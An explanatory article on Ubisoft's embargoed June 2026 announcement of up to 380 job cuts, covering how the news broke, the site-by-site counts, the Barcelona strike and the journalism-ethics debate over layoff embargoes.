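# Ubisoft's embargoed announcement of 380 job cuts, June 2026

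## What happened on 10 June 2026

On 10 June 2026 the French video game publisher Ubisoft told its staff that it was closing its studios in Winnipeg, Canada, and Belgrade, Serbia, and that up to 380 people across the company could lose their jobs. It also told a number of reporters under a press embargo, on the condition that they publish nothing before 1 pm Eastern time. Games companies routinely use embargoes for reviews and product announcements, but using one for layoffs was unusual enough that people were arguing about the embargo as well as the cuts by the end of the day.

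Ubisoft, one of the larger game companies, had 16,590 employees on 31 March 2026, according to Game World Observer. Its best-known series are *Assassin's Creed*, *Far Cry* and *Rainbow Six*. Several studios usually work on each big game, and Winnipeg and Belgrade were mostly in supporting roles. Winnipeg worked on the company's game engines, and Belgrade helped with titles such as *The Crew 2* and *Skull and Bones*. By June the company was well into a cost-cutting programme. It aimed to cut its fixed costs (mainly salaries and offices) by €500 million by March 2028, according to The Game Business' *Ubisoft to close Winnipeg and Belgrade studios. 380 roles at risk*, and it had already closed studios in Stockholm and Halifax in January. VGC's *Ubisoft is laying off 166 staff in its Montréal and Québec City* (2026) reported further cuts on 19 November.

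Game publishers ordinarily use embargoes for reviews. A publisher sends critics the finished game some days before it goes on sale, and they agree to hold their reviews until a set hour. This gives critics time to play the game properly without racing each other to publish, and it gives the publisher a block of coverage at a time it has chosen. An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it, so a reporter who learns the same facts from someone else can publish at once.

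Reporters usually learn of layoffs from somebody who has lost a job, then ask the company to confirm them. Companies do not often come to reporters first, as Nathan Grayson pointed out in Aftermath's *Ubisoft Embargoes Journalists Reporting On Latest Round Of Layoffs*. Aftermath is a games site run by its own writers. It dates Grayson's article to 10 June, and the article is the main source for how the embargo worked.

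### The morning

All times here are Eastern. The embargo ended at 1 pm, which was noon in Winnipeg, 6 pm in Britain and 7 pm in Belgrade.

On Wednesday morning, managers in Winnipeg called the staff into a meeting and told them that the studio was closing. Mike Straw, executive editor of the games news site Insider Gaming, described the meeting in *BREAKING NEWS*, the report that made the closure public. He got the story from people inside Ubisoft, without the press office's involvement.

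Straw's report has no time on it, but *Ubisoft is shutting down its Winnipeg studio* (2026), from the Canadian technology site MobileSyrup, credits Insider Gaming with the story and includes a correction timed at 12:07 pm. The correction lowered the number of affected staff from about 85 to about 65, a figure Ubisoft Canada had confirmed. Straw made the same correction. The closure was therefore public, and Ubisoft had confirmed the number of staff affected, at least 53 minutes before the embargo ended.

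A post on X from an account called Pirat_Nation repeated the incorrect figure of 85 and the detail about the morning meeting, crediting both to Insider Gaming. Bounding Into Comics' *Ubisoft Closes Two Studios As Restructuring Continues* embedded the post.

Shortly after Straw published, dismissed workers started posting about the closure on LinkedIn, where anyone with an account could read their posts. One programmer, who had been at the studio for about six years, opened with "It is officially my turn to make one of these posts." Another, who had been there five and a half years, wrote of joining a large group of colleagues looking for work.

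Straw wrote about Winnipeg and about developers whom Ubisoft had taken off *Rainbow Six* games but not dismissed, and did not mention Belgrade. MobileSyrup added the Belgrade closure only at 3:29 pm. The earliest report with a known time that includes both studios and the total of 380 appeared just after the embargo ended. Somebody may have published the Belgrade news sooner, because Palumbo (2026), in *Ubisoft’s Sixth Layoff Round of 2026 Claims Winnipeg and Belgrade*, credits the French newspaper Les Echos with revealing both closures but does not say when. On the available evidence, the claim that "the news was already out" is true of Winnipeg but unproven for the rest.

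### Ubisoft's approach to reporters

Meanwhile, Ubisoft was contacting other outlets. Straw was the first to claim publicly that several well-known ones had received the news under embargo. Aftermath then asked reporters at multiple outlets, who confirmed the claim. The embargo's existence and its end at 1 pm are therefore among the best-supported facts in this story.

Some of those reporters also said that Ubisoft had told them it would announce something soon and asked them to respect an embargo. They learned that the announcement was about layoffs only after they had agreed. Few people would object to such a prior agreement for a new trailer, but Grayson thought reporters might have hesitated or refused if they had known the subject was layoffs. His article does not give the number of reporters who agreed this way, their names, or their outlets.

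Ubisoft contacted reporters fairly close to 1 pm, though Grayson gives no exact hour. Reporters who first heard about the cuts from Ubisoft therefore had little time to publish early, even if they hadn't promised to wait.

In at least one case, Ubisoft explained the embargo by saying that staff in Belgrade were still being told the news, according to reporters who talked to Aftermath. There is no independent record of when the Belgrade staff heard. If Ubisoft was telling reporters this around midday Eastern, it was already about six in the evening in Belgrade, which is late for a staff meeting but possible under the circumstances. Vreme's *Ubisoft shuts down studio in Belgrade* (2026), published in Belgrade the following afternoon, reports that about a hundred people were losing their jobs but does not give the time they found out.

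### One o'clock and after

The embargo ended at 1 pm. Kotaku's story, *Ubisoft Closing Two Studios And Cutting Up To 380 Staff* (Gach, 2026), is timestamped 1:08. It reported both closures, the reorganisation in Barcelona, the cuts in publishing (the side of the company that markets and sells the games) and the total of 380. Gach credited Insider Gaming with the Winnipeg news and attributed the total to "a source familiar with the ongoing restructuring".

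Other outlets used similar wording. PC Gamer's *Ubisoft closes another 2 studios, lays off hundreds more employees* cites "a source familiar with the matter". VGC's *Ubisoft is closing multiple studios, resulting in up to 380 job losses* uses "VGC understands", and Phillips (2026), in *Ubisoft Closing 2 More Studios Amid Further Cuts and Job Losses*, wrote "IGN understands". The Game Business gave the total without a source. Readers would normally take phrases like these to mean that an insider had talked, but a reporter might also use them after hearing from a press officer who did not want to be quoted. The wording alone can't show which happened at any particular outlet. None of these reports mentions an embargo.

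Coverage slowed for the rest of the afternoon. Engadget's *Ubisoft reportedly shuts down more studios and lays off staff in Barcelona* (Campbell, 2026) still used the word "reportedly" at 2:37 pm. A Canadian television network's *Ubisoft closing Winnipeg studio, impacting 65 employees* (Lefebvre, 2026) followed at 5:07 pm and led with the Winnipeg closure.

Insider Gaming, meanwhile, kept publishing from its own sources. Its co-founder and editor-in-chief, Tom Henderson, reported that Ubisoft had announced the Barcelona layoffs in an internal email. His article *Dozens of Employees Laid Off at Ubisoft San Francisco Offices* reported that staff there heard in an internal meeting that same day. The two offices probably got the news at different hours.

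Then there was the message to the whole company. Ubisoft posted it on its internal communications channel, and the text is in Henderson, in *Ubisoft Announces Approximately 380 Employees Could be Impacted by Restructuring Changes*. It is short, and careful about what Ubisoft had decided and what it had only proposed:

- The closures of Winnipeg and Belgrade were decisions.
- The restructuring in Barcelona was a proposal, on which Ubisoft had opened consultations with employee representatives.
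- Changes to the publishing organisation were "underway", with no number attached.
- Taken together, and "pending consultations", up to 380 employees "could be impacted".

Ubisoft's stated reasons for the cuts were a simpler organisation, a lower cost base and reduced activity after recent portfolio reviews. It did not mention AI. It said the cuts were no reflection on the talent or commitment of the people affected, and that local managers were speaking to employees directly.

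Nobody has published the time this message went out. Henderson later said that when each Insider Gaming story appeared, the affected teams already knew, but Ubisoft had not yet made a company-wide announcement. If so, the message came after at least the first story, and employees in unaffected offices could have read about Winnipeg online before hearing about it from Ubisoft.

### What Ubisoft asked, answered and ignored

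After some of the stories had gone live, Ubisoft also contacted Insider Gaming. The only source for this exchange is Henderson, whom 80 Level's *Ubisoft Closes 2 Studios & Lays Off Around 380 Employees* quotes at length. He said the company told Insider Gaming that the information was under embargo. Insider Gaming had neither received nor agreed to an embargo, so it did not break one, although 80 Level's subheading describes the embargo as "broken". Henderson called the message "weird but understandable", because people should hear such news from their employer first. He does not mention any request to take the stories down, and Ubisoft has not publicly given its account of the exchange.

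Ubisoft commented selectively that week. Ubisoft Canada confirmed the Winnipeg figure to MobileSyrup. An unnamed "Ubisoft source" told Straw in two sentences that *Rainbow Six Siege* remained a strong brand and that adjusting team sizes was normal practice, which sounds more like a press office statement than a leak. When Palumbo wrote that Montréal had suffered layoffs too, Ubisoft contacted the site to say that there were no "production layoffs" there, which does not rule out other kinds of layoff.

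Ubisoft had set an hour for its announcement but made no public statement under its own name when that hour came. Aftermath asked the company for details about the embargo and had received no reply by the time it published. Henderson asked for comment on San Francisco. Game Informer was also waiting for an answer when it published *Ubisoft Announces More Studio Closures And Layoffs Amid New Organizational Restructuring* (Stewart, 2026), which takes the company's explanation from the internal message as printed by Insider Gaming. There was still no public statement on 11 June, according to TheSixthAxis' *Report* (2026).

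Only Ubisoft could say how many outlets it approached, whether any refused, why it asked them to agree before it named the subject, and when the last person in Belgrade found out.

### The reaction

IBTimes UK's *Ubisoft Announces 380 Job Cuts Like a Game Reveal Under Embargo* is probably the least accurate account. Critics made the comparison with a game reveal. Ubisoft never presented the cuts that way, and the similarity is limited to the embargo and the fixed hour. IBTimes UK also wrote that the company had confirmed the layoffs "to the press first", which may be partly right for Belgrade but is wrong for Winnipeg, where staff heard in the morning and then told the press. It wrote that "most other outlets" received the news under embargo, but Aftermath had spoken to reporters at "multiple" outlets and made no claim about most. It also wrongly placed Tom Henderson at Aftermath. He edits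 Insider Gaming, the site that published without an embargo.

The mistake about Henderson matters a little because it presents a participant as a commentator. IBTimes UK quotes him saying the industry is on "quite dangerous ground when we start abiding by embargoes about layoffs". He was defending his own site's decision to publish against the company, which had just told him the news was under embargo.

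Aftermath reported that some developers and members of the press also objected on social media, saying that outlets which had accepted the embargo were in effect doing Ubisoft's job for it. They were criticising other journalists at least as much as Ubisoft. On Reddit, the anger was directed more at the company. One user quoted by IBTimes UK thought that after a year of layoff news Ubisoft wanted "to control the flow of information to their liking". The same article paraphrased others as wanting the company to close, or telling developers never to work for a big corporate studio.

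Some of the trade and fan press also objected. The writer at 80 Level disagreed with Henderson's "understandable" and called the embargo an attempt to silence outlets and limit the damage to Ubisoft's reputation. Clownfish TV's *Ubisoft closes two studios and tried to silence the layoff news* (2026), an opinion piece, criticised the outlets that had "mostly played along" and blamed this on a games press that was too small and too dependent on publishers to refuse.

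Ubisoft employees posted on LinkedIn about the job cuts rather than the embargo. Those in Winnipeg wrote about the closure and needing work. PC Gamer cited a post by Mataoui Chakib Souleyman, a programmer at Ubisoft's Paris studio, for the figure that 28% of the Barcelona workforce stood to lose their jobs. IBTimes UK called the response a "massive backlash", but nobody counted the posts or surveyed anyone, so it is impossible to say how many people were angry about the embargo rather than the layoffs.

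## Which jobs were cut, and what the figure of 380 counts

The figure of 380 was the largest number of jobs that Ubisoft expected to cut, and some of those cuts depended on talks with employee representatives that had just begun. A job at risk is one that the employer proposes to cut, but the person who holds it may still keep it or move to another. Most outlets kept the words "up to" from Ubisoft's internal message, but Game World Observer dropped them and wrote that the company would part ways with 380 employees.

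The 380 jobs were 2.3% of Ubisoft's workforce of 16,590, but the cuts were spread very unevenly. Winnipeg and Belgrade lost all their staff, and Barcelona stood to lose more than a quarter.

### The count, site by site

Ubisoft never published a breakdown, so the only way to get one is to add up the reports on each office.

The Winnipeg cuts are the easiest to count, because Ubisoft Canada confirmed the corrected figure of about 65, the studio's whole staff. VGC reported that the studio had around 100 employees, possibly from an older count. In 2022, Ubisoft said it would expand the studio to 300 people by 2030, according to BetaKit's *Ubisoft closes Winnipeg office, laying off another 65 staff*.

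Reports usually put the number of jobs cut in Belgrade at about 100. The Nerd Stash attributed this figure to Insider Gaming and wrote that it covered the whole studio. Stewart and the Belgrade outlet Vreme gave roughly the same number. Ubisoft does not seem to have confirmed it.

Ubisoft proposed cutting up to 51 jobs in Barcelona. This brings the total for the three studios to about 216 (65 + 100 + 51) and leaves up to 164 for the global publishing organisation. The 164 could be off by several jobs in either direction because the Belgrade figure is approximate.

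### Whether San Francisco is included

Henderson's sources put the layoffs at Ubisoft's San Francisco office at between 50 and 100. The exact figure came from a WARN notice, the advance notice of a mass layoff that US law requires from larger employers. LayoffTracker's *Ubisoft*, which reproduces the notice, lists 93 permanent layoffs at 300 Mission Street, effective 10 August.

The 380 cuts probably include the 93 layoffs in San Francisco. Henderson tied those layoffs to the changes in global publishing, where Ubisoft planned up to 164 cuts, well above 93. Ubisoft had closed its development studio in the city in late 2024, and the people who remained worked in areas such as IT and marketing. The 93 seem unlikely to be additional. That would raise the day's total to as many as 473, and it would mean that Ubisoft planned all the publishing cuts in the 380 for places other than the office where,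 by Henderson's account, much of the publishing organisation sat.

LayoffTracker lists a second notice with the same dates, for 17 permanent layoffs in Cary, North Carolina. Including them would bring the American total to 110 and leave up to 54 publishing cuts in the rest of the world. But Red Storm Entertainment, a Ubisoft studio that had lost about 105 people in March, is also in Cary, so the 17 layoffs may not have been in publishing.

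At least one journalist, Riendeau, counted the 93 separately from about 340 job losses from the closure of Winnipeg and Belgrade, in *Ubisoft lays off 93 employees at San Francisco office amid ongoing restructuring*. Those two studios had only about 165 employees, so the 340 must include people from elsewhere. My guess is that it may also include Barcelona's 51 and 120 developers whom Ubisoft took off *Rainbow Six Siege*, which would bring the total to 336.

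PC Gamer also cited a report in Les Echos that more cuts were coming in Ubisoft's American operations. It is unclear whether these were the San Francisco layoffs or a later round. A list of job titles would probably settle this, but Hoodline's *Ubisoft Slashes 93 Jobs At San Francisco Mission Street Office* (2026), relaying the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that the filing had none and that Ubisoft had offered no further details.

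### The Rainbow Six developers

Some reports gave totals that were far too high because they counted people who still had jobs. Ubisoft had taken about 170 developers off *Rainbow Six* projects, at least 100 of them in Montréal. Straw counted 120 from *Rainbow Six Siege* and around 50 from its mobile version and an unannounced game, and his sources said these "aren't additional layoffs at the moment". Game World Observer and PocketGamer.biz's *Ubisoft closes Winnipeg and Belgrade studios as up to 380 roles impacted* both reported that Ubisoft would move the developers to other projects.

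Two sites working from the same Insider Gaming story got this wrong. Gfinity Esports' *Ubisoft Shuts Down Studio That Worked on Assassin's Creed and Far Cry* (2026), labelled "Status: Confirmed", reported that both groups had been let go. Tech4Gamers' *Ubisoft Lays Off Even More Employees, Shutters Winnipeg Studio* wrote that they had lost their positions. Both articles also used the old figure of 85 for Winnipeg, so the figures in each add up to 255 lost jobs in Canada, when the real number was about 65.

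The 170 can't be part of the 380. Together with the 216 jobs in Winnipeg, Belgrade and Barcelona they make 386, which is over the maximum even without any cuts in publishing. Ubisoft also denied that they were included, in one of its few statements that week from a named spokesperson. Caroline Stelmach, a PR manager, told The Logic that the layoffs affected no other Canadian studios.

Straw was right to add "at the moment". In October Ubisoft said it would shut down *Rainbow Six Mobile* in January 2027, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Ubisoft poised to close Helsinki studio RedLynx, with 52 jobs at risk* (2026). In November it cut 166 jobs in Montréal and Québec City. Some of the people affected had been on projects that Ubisoft had cancelled or refocused, and it could not reassign others because it had fewer active projects, according to an IGN report quoted in MacLeod's *Just As The Sun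 Rises And Sets, More Layoffs Hit Ubisoft* (2026). Nobody has reported whether any of the 170 were among those affected in November.

### The dispute in Barcelona

Ubisoft wanted its Barcelona studio to work only on *Rainbow Six*. Part of the studio had been making *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced*, a remake of a 2013 pirate game. One of the employees at risk told LeBlanc that fewer than 50 people had built Barcelona's share of the game in two and a half years, including all the swimming and underwater sections, the naval contracts and several main quests (*Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced Developer Ubisoft Barcelona Goes On Strike*, 2026). The proposed cuts covered 51 people, 28% of the studio, which was close to the size of that team.

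The workers' main grievance was that they had seen the layoffs coming and Ubisoft had done nothing about it. Ubisoft usually gives a team its next project well before the current one is finished, sometimes a year ahead, according to Insider Gaming's *Ubisoft Barcelona Celebrates Successful Assassin’s Creed Black Flag Resynced Launch With Layoffs*. The Barcelona team had been raising concerns about having no next project since the summer of 2025, but never got one. Ubisoft disbanded the team days after it finished work on *Black Flag Resynced*. Employees told Insider Gaming they thought the layoffs were premeditated and would have happened however well the game did.

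They were probably right on the last point. Ubisoft announced the proposal on 10 June, a month before the game went on sale on 9 July, so it can't have been a response to sales. It is harder to say whether anyone had planned the layoffs as far back as 2025. Ubisoft cancelled at least six games during its restructuring, so it had fewer new projects to assign. The team may have waited so long because Ubisoft had decided to get rid of it, or because Ubisoft hadn't decided what to do with it.

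The workers' union, the Coordinadora Sindical del Videojuego (CSVI), called strikes for every Tuesday and Thursday afternoon from 30 June to 16 July, six in all. Henderson, in *Ubisoft Barcelona to Strike Following Latest Restructuring Which Will Layoff 51 Developers*, listed the demands:

- a new project for the studio that would keep all 51 people in work
- a commitment to no further collective dismissals for at least five years
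- the promotions that Ubisoft had agreed to and then frozen
- a return to working from home for 60% of the month
- a review of salaries and benefits

The game sold two million copies on its first day, which made the strike a much bigger story. VGC's *Assassin’s Creed Black Flag Resynced studio Ubisoft Barcelona strikes* and LeBlanc both described a three-day strike beginning on 14 July. Henderson's published schedule had six dates, the last two being 14 and 16 July, so either the union added a day or the outlets misunderstood the plan.

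The two sides also described the same 51 jobs differently. The union said 51 workers "will lose their jobs in the coming weeks". A Ubisoft spokesperson told VGC that the proposal "may impact up to 51 employees" and that the company would make no final decision until the consultation was over. Ubisoft's wording described the procedure accurately, but it understandably gave little reassurance to people whose team no longer existed.

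About 90 people came to a rally outside the studio on 14 July, according to the employee who talked to LeBlanc. The employee called Ubisoft's offer "very bad" and said that negotiations would continue on 16 July. Neither side appears to have published the outcome. In a summary of the year written in November, MacLeod mentions only that Ubisoft restructured the studio. The final number of dismissals is therefore unknown, both in Barcelona and for the round of cuts as a whole.

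Ubisoft Mobile Barcelona is a separate studio that the June cuts did not affect. Its strike in September was about remote working rather than the job cuts, according to Catalan News' *Nearly half of Ubisoft staff supports first day of strike* (2026).

### The other cuts of 2026

Ubisoft had begun the year by closing its studio in Halifax, Canada. BetaKit reported that 71 people lost their jobs, shortly after a majority of them had voted to form a union. Ubisoft attributed the closure to cost-cutting and said it was unrelated to the vote. The workers reached a settlement with the company a few months later, according to MobileSyrup. The timing looks bad for Ubisoft, but it closed its Stockholm studio in the same month as part of the same savings programme, and the settlement does not establish why it closed the Halifax studio.

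Later in January, Ubisoft proposed cutting up to 200 jobs at its headquarters near Paris, about 18% of the staff there, according to VGC. Eurofound, an EU agency that keeps a database of large restructurings, puts the share at roughly 5%, but its own count of 1,100 headquarters employees also gives about 18%. Workers in France and Italy went on strike against the restructuring in February.

Ubisoft announced its next cuts on 14 October, four months after those in June. It proposed closing RedLynx, the Finnish studio behind the *Trials* series, and said it was cutting jobs in Singapore. Some reports put the Singapore cuts at 72 jobs and others at 70. Gamereactor's *RedLynx Closure Proposed as Ubisoft Cuts Singapore Staff* (2026) traced the difference to a GameSpot article that used 72 in its opening and then reproduced a Ubisoft statement with 70.

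News of the German cuts came a day later. *Ubisoft planning significant layoffs across three German game studios* (Valentine, 2026) relayed a report by the newsletter Game File that about 100 jobs, around one in six, would be cut. Ubisoft confirmed that it had proposed a voluntary departure plan, in which employees accept money to leave, but did not confirm the number. The 166 job cuts in Canada followed on 19 November, this time with a public statement, which Gematsu printed in *Ubisoft lays off 166 staff at Montreal and Quebec studios* (2026).

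| Month | Where | Jobs | What Ubisoft announced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Halifax | 71 | Closure | BetaKit |
| January | Stockholm and Massive Entertainment (Sweden) | about 55 | Closure of Stockholm; layoffs | Palumbo |
| January | Abu Dhabi | 29 | Layoffs | Palumbo |
| January | Paris headquarters | up to 200 | Proposal | Eurofound |
| February | Toronto | 40 | Layoffs | Palumbo |
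| March | Red Storm (North Carolina) | 105 | Layoffs; end of game development | Palumbo |
| June | Winnipeg, Belgrade, Barcelona, publishing | up to 380 | Two closures, a proposal in Barcelona, publishing cuts | Henderson |
| October | RedLynx (Helsinki) | up to 52 | Proposed closure | Mobilegamer.biz |
| October | Singapore | 70 | Job cuts | Gamereactor |
| October | Düsseldorf, Mainz and Berlin | about 100 | Proposed voluntary departures | Valentine |
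| November | Montréal and Québec City | 166 | Layoffs | Gematsu |

The rows add up to nearly 1,270 jobs, but that is not the number of people Ubisoft laid off in 2026. About 400 of the cuts (Paris, Barcelona, RedLynx and Germany) were still proposals when Ubisoft announced them or the press reported them, and some of the people affected may have left voluntarily or stayed.

Outlets also disagree about how many rounds there were, because there is no agreed definition of a round. Palumbo called the June cuts the sixth round of the year, which works if Halifax, Sweden and Abu Dhabi count as three separate rounds, followed by Toronto, Red Storm and June. Palumbo's total of 680 jobs is the sum of those six and leaves out the 200 in Paris. One Percent Lows' *Ubisoft lays off 166 staff at Montreal and Quebec City offices* (2026) called the November cuts the fifth round, though they would be at least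 the ninth by Palumbo's method, and put the total so far at around 700 jobs.

One Percent Lows did not list the rounds it counted. Its figure of 700 is close to the 701 left in the table after removing all the proposals and June's publishing cuts, but that may be a coincidence.

### Why the fall in headcount is a different number

In November, Kleffmann (2026) reported in *Ubisoft Merges Two Creative Houses, Establishes an AI Department* that Ubisoft had reduced its workforce by 1,100 in half a year. This even larger figure is not necessarily a count of layoffs.

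Headcount, the number of people on the payroll on a given day, falls when a company dismisses people, but also when it does not replace those who resign, retire or reach the end of a contract. Ubisoft has openly relied on not replacing people who leave. In its results for the first half of the previous financial year, Ubisoft (2025) said its savings would come from "targeted restructurings and continued discipline in recruitment", where discipline in recruitment means hiring fewer people.

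Ubisoft's financial year starts in April, so the six months were presumably April to September 2026. The only new round in the table during that time was the one in June. Even if all 380 of those jobs had gone by the end of September, along with all 200 in Paris and all 105 at Red Storm, the total would be 685. That would leave at least 415 people who left in some other way, or in cuts that the table doesn't include.

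The dates don't match either. The San Francisco employees learned of their layoffs in June, but the layoffs did not take effect until August, and the October and November cuts came too late to affect the half-year figure. New hires can also offset layoffs, leaving headcount unchanged.

Ubisoft had 17,097 employees in September 2025, 1,500 fewer than a year before. The headline of WN Hub's *Ubisoft Report* wrongly described this drop in headcount as 1,500 layoffs.

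## Was the embargo justified?

The best argument for the embargo is that people in Belgrade might otherwise have learned from a headline that they were losing their jobs. If Ubisoft was telling the truth about this risk, a short wait was reasonable. But the risk doesn't justify asking reporters to promise silence before they knew what the news was. It also leaves open whether an outlet should tell its readers that a story came from the company.

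Hardly anyone defended the embargo publicly. Ubisoft gave its reason to at least one reporter but never publicly, so much of the case for it comes from concessions by two critics of the embargo, Nathan Grayson and Tom Henderson.

### The case against it

Grayson argues in Aftermath that companies often give workers little time to prepare for layoffs, emotionally or financially, and that these workers "deserve all the advance notice they can get", whoever it comes from. Someone who knows their job is about to go can put off signing a lease, or start applying for work before a hundred colleagues do. A reporter who knows and says nothing leaves that person less time to prepare, for the employer's benefit.

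Critics also objected that Ubisoft had chosen when news of the job cuts would break, which Clownfish TV compared to a marketing campaign. When layoffs leak, the people losing their jobs usually give the first accounts, and the company has to respond. If the company instead briefs several outlets under embargo, the first stories depend on what it chose to tell them, and reporters have had little time to find anyone who would describe the cuts differently. Clownfish TV also thought that many identical stories would bury the original reporting, but that mostly didn't happen, as Kotaku, Stewart, TheSixthAxis and BetaKit all credited Insider Gaming.

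Another criticism is that reporters who waited were working for Ubisoft. Grayson called waiting complicity, and thought it was especially hard to defend once some employees knew about the closure and were discussing it publicly. Henderson said in a statement printed by 80 Level that "it has NEVER been the media's job to protect a company". IBTimes UK quotes him as saying that he was not glad to have published articles about layoffs, but was glad that his site had done what it was supposed to do.

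This last charge is stronger than it first looks, because reporters got much less from this embargo than they get from an ordinary one. A critic who holds a review gets several days with the game, while a reporter who agreed to hold the layoffs got the news shortly before everyone else, with barely enough time to make a phone call. Ubisoft got an orderly announcement for very little in return. Straw had meanwhile learned of the Winnipeg closure from people inside the company, so a games site could evidently report at least some of the news without Ubisoft's help.

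None of the articles criticising Ubisoft named another employer that had briefed the press on layoffs under embargo. Grayson wrote that plenty of games and tech companies had confirmed layoffs to reporters before, which is different from briefing them under embargo. Embargoed layoff announcements may be more common than this suggests, because the public never learns of an embargo if every reporter keeps to it and nobody mentions it afterwards.

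### The case for it

Grayson also gave one of the better defences of waiting. He wrote that people generally think an employer has failed badly when its staff learn from journalists that they are losing their jobs, and that early reports can cause panic while reporters are still working out who is affected. Henderson called Ubisoft's message to Insider Gaming "understandable" for much the same reason.

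Confusion similar to what Grayson described did occur that day. Insider Gaming at first overstated the job losses in Winnipeg, and two other sites wrote that Ubisoft had dismissed the *Rainbow Six* developers. A developer in Montréal could have read online that they had lost their job when they hadn't. One accurate briefing for everybody might have prevented some of this, although Ubisoft published no breakdown that would have settled the numbers.

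The wait was also short, so publishing immediately would have given workers only a little more notice. Ubisoft had already decided to close its Belgrade studio, and a programmer there could probably have done little with the extra time. But a worker who found out from a phone notification on the way home would remember it for years.

That makes Grayson's argument about advance notice weaker here than in general. Warnings help most when they come weeks or months ahead, and reporters get those from employees, not from a press office on the day of an announcement. The embargo began and ended on 10 June, so it did not affect those early warnings.

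80 Level's charge that Ubisoft was trying to silence outlets is too strong for an embargo that ended at 1 pm the same day. The charge better fits Ubisoft's message to Insider Gaming, because that site had never agreed to an embargo.

A more serious weakness in the defence is that, if Ubisoft wanted Belgrade staff to hear from their managers first, it could have briefed the press afterwards. Instead, reporters knew about the closure before some of the people losing their jobs. An embargo limits the risk of a leak, but briefing reporters early created part of that risk.

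Ubisoft might answer that it had no choice by then. Once the Winnipeg story was out, reporters were going to make calls, and some would have reached Belgrade. An embargo could delay their stories for a while in exchange for the full details. Whether that defence works depends on whether Ubisoft planned the embargo before Straw's story appeared or improvised it afterwards, which would be easier to forgive. Nobody has reported which it did.

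Grayson called the embargo "in many ways, a no-win situation". Publishing early might mean that somebody in Belgrade learned from a reporter that they had lost their job, while waiting helped a company that Grayson thought deserved no help. He put most of the blame on companies and the laws that govern them, but he also asked why some reporters' first instinct was to agree to the embargo, and whether a system built around products and release dates was making it harder for them to investigate when they needed to.

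### Whom the delay protected

It depends on the office. The embargo ended at a single moment, but that moment fell at very different points in the working day.

| Office | Local time at 1 pm Eastern | When staff heard | What the embargo did for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winnipeg | noon | Morning meeting | Nothing; the closure was already public |
| Belgrade | 7 pm | Some perhaps still hearing shortly before the embargo ended | May have spared some from reading it first |
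| Barcelona | 7 pm | That day, hour unknown | Unclear |
| San Francisco | 10 am | Internal meeting that day, hour unknown | Unclear |

Belgrade is the only office for which Ubisoft is known to have offered the explanation. Ubisoft's internal message, as Henderson published it, supports that explanation a little. It says local managers "are engaging directly with employees", in the present tense, so some conversations were probably still going on when Ubisoft posted it. Managers may have been breaking the news, or only answering questions from people who already knew.

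San Francisco fits the explanation less well. The embargo lifted at one o'clock in New York, which is ten in the morning in California, when many people have only just started work. If the staff meeting that Henderson reported was at nine, employees there heard before the embargo lifted, but if it was at eleven, the first reports of cuts in Ubisoft's publishing organisation were already online. A company choosing the hour only for its employees' sake might have picked a later one, although that would have left more time for leaks.

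Henderson defended his site by saying that the affected teams knew before each story went live, and that this was how Insider Gaming found out. This is plausible, since people can't usually leak their own dismissal before they know about it, and it is consistent with what happened in Winnipeg. But he added that there were "probably a few people who were affected and didn't know", which concedes more than "understandable" did. If he was right, a story can follow the official notice to a team and still reach some of its members before their manager does, for example if they were on holiday, off sick or not at the meeting.

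These two accounts could both be true. Henderson was talking about teams that Insider Gaming had written about, and Ubisoft was talking about Belgrade, which Straw's Winnipeg story didn't mention. Straw could publish that story without exposing anyone in Belgrade, and Ubisoft may still have had good reason to keep the Belgrade closure quiet a little longer.

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association whose code of ethics many newsrooms use as a reference, asks reporters to balance the public's need for information against potential harm or discomfort. By that standard it would have been reasonable to publish the Winnipeg closure immediately and hold back Belgrade until staff there had heard. Ubisoft's embargo seems to have covered everything at once. For Belgrade that may have protected employees, but for Winnipeg the only possible beneficiary was Ubisoft, which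 got tidier coverage. (The stock market in Paris had also closed by then, which matters for a company with legal duties to its investors.)

### Promising before knowing the subject

Some of the reporters who talked to Aftermath had agreed to the embargo knowing only that Ubisoft would announce something soon. Asking for agreement on those terms is the hardest part of Ubisoft's conduct to defend, because it had nothing to do with protecting Belgrade. Ubisoft could have told reporters that the news was about job cuts and that some staff didn't know yet, without naming a studio, and let them decide for themselves.

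One answer is that the reporters were obliged to honor the embargo because they had agreed to it. Nobody forced them to agree, and they could have asked what the news was first. Reporters also need sources to believe them when they promise to keep something quiet. A dismissed worker deciding whether to talk would not be reassured by a journalist who breaks agreements when a story turns out to be bigger than expected.

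The other answer is that reporters can't agree to an embargo without knowing roughly what it covers. A games reporter who gets a message from Ubisoft about an upcoming announcement will naturally expect a trailer or a release date. Ubisoft knew the news was layoffs, and knew or should have known that this would matter to reporters. It took their agreement to an embargo on game news and applied it to job cuts.

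The SPJ code has a line that fits both answers: "Be cautious when making promises, but keep the promises they make." Read strictly, it means that a reporter who agreed too quickly was at fault but should still have kept quiet until 1 pm. That seems about right for information the reporter had only from Ubisoft. A reporter who felt tricked could have told the company before publishing that the deal was off, which would at least have been honest. But with so little time left, many would still have been arguing about it at 1 pm.

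It seems wrong to stretch the promise any further than that. A reporter who had agreed to the embargo could still read Straw's story and the LinkedIn posts, as anyone could, and a promise to Ubisoft should not stop anyone from writing about what is already public. In 1945, the Associated Press correspondent Edward Kennedy promised Allied commanders to hold the news of Germany's surrender, then sent it out after German radio had announced it. The agency fired him. In 2012, long after his death, its president apologised for how it had treated him. Kennedy's case is only a partial match, because he knew what he was agreeing to keep secret, but both cases raise the question of whether a promise still binds a reporter once the news is out.

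Agreeing to an embargo without knowing its subject is riskiest for a reporter who is already working on the story. Suppose a Winnipeg programmer calls a reporter about the job cuts, and half an hour later Ubisoft asks the reporter to respect an embargo on an unspecified announcement. The reporter assumes it's about a game and agrees. Ubisoft could then argue that the embargo also covers the Winnipeg story, and the reporter would have to prove where each fact came from. There is no evidence that this happened on 10 June, but the risk is a good reason to ask what the subject is before agreeing.

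#### What the FDA did in 2014

The best-known dispute over this kind of embargo involved the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gave selected reporters an early briefing in April 2014 on its plan to regulate electronic cigarettes. As usual, the reporters had to hold their stories until the official announcement, but they also had to agree not to ask outsiders for comment before then. *The New York Times* disclosed the second condition in its report. Charles Seife, a science journalist and journalism professor, later reconstructed the episode for *Scientific American* in *How the FDA Manipulates the Media* (2016). He objected that such terms reduced reporters to stenographers because they could not check anything with people who might disagree.

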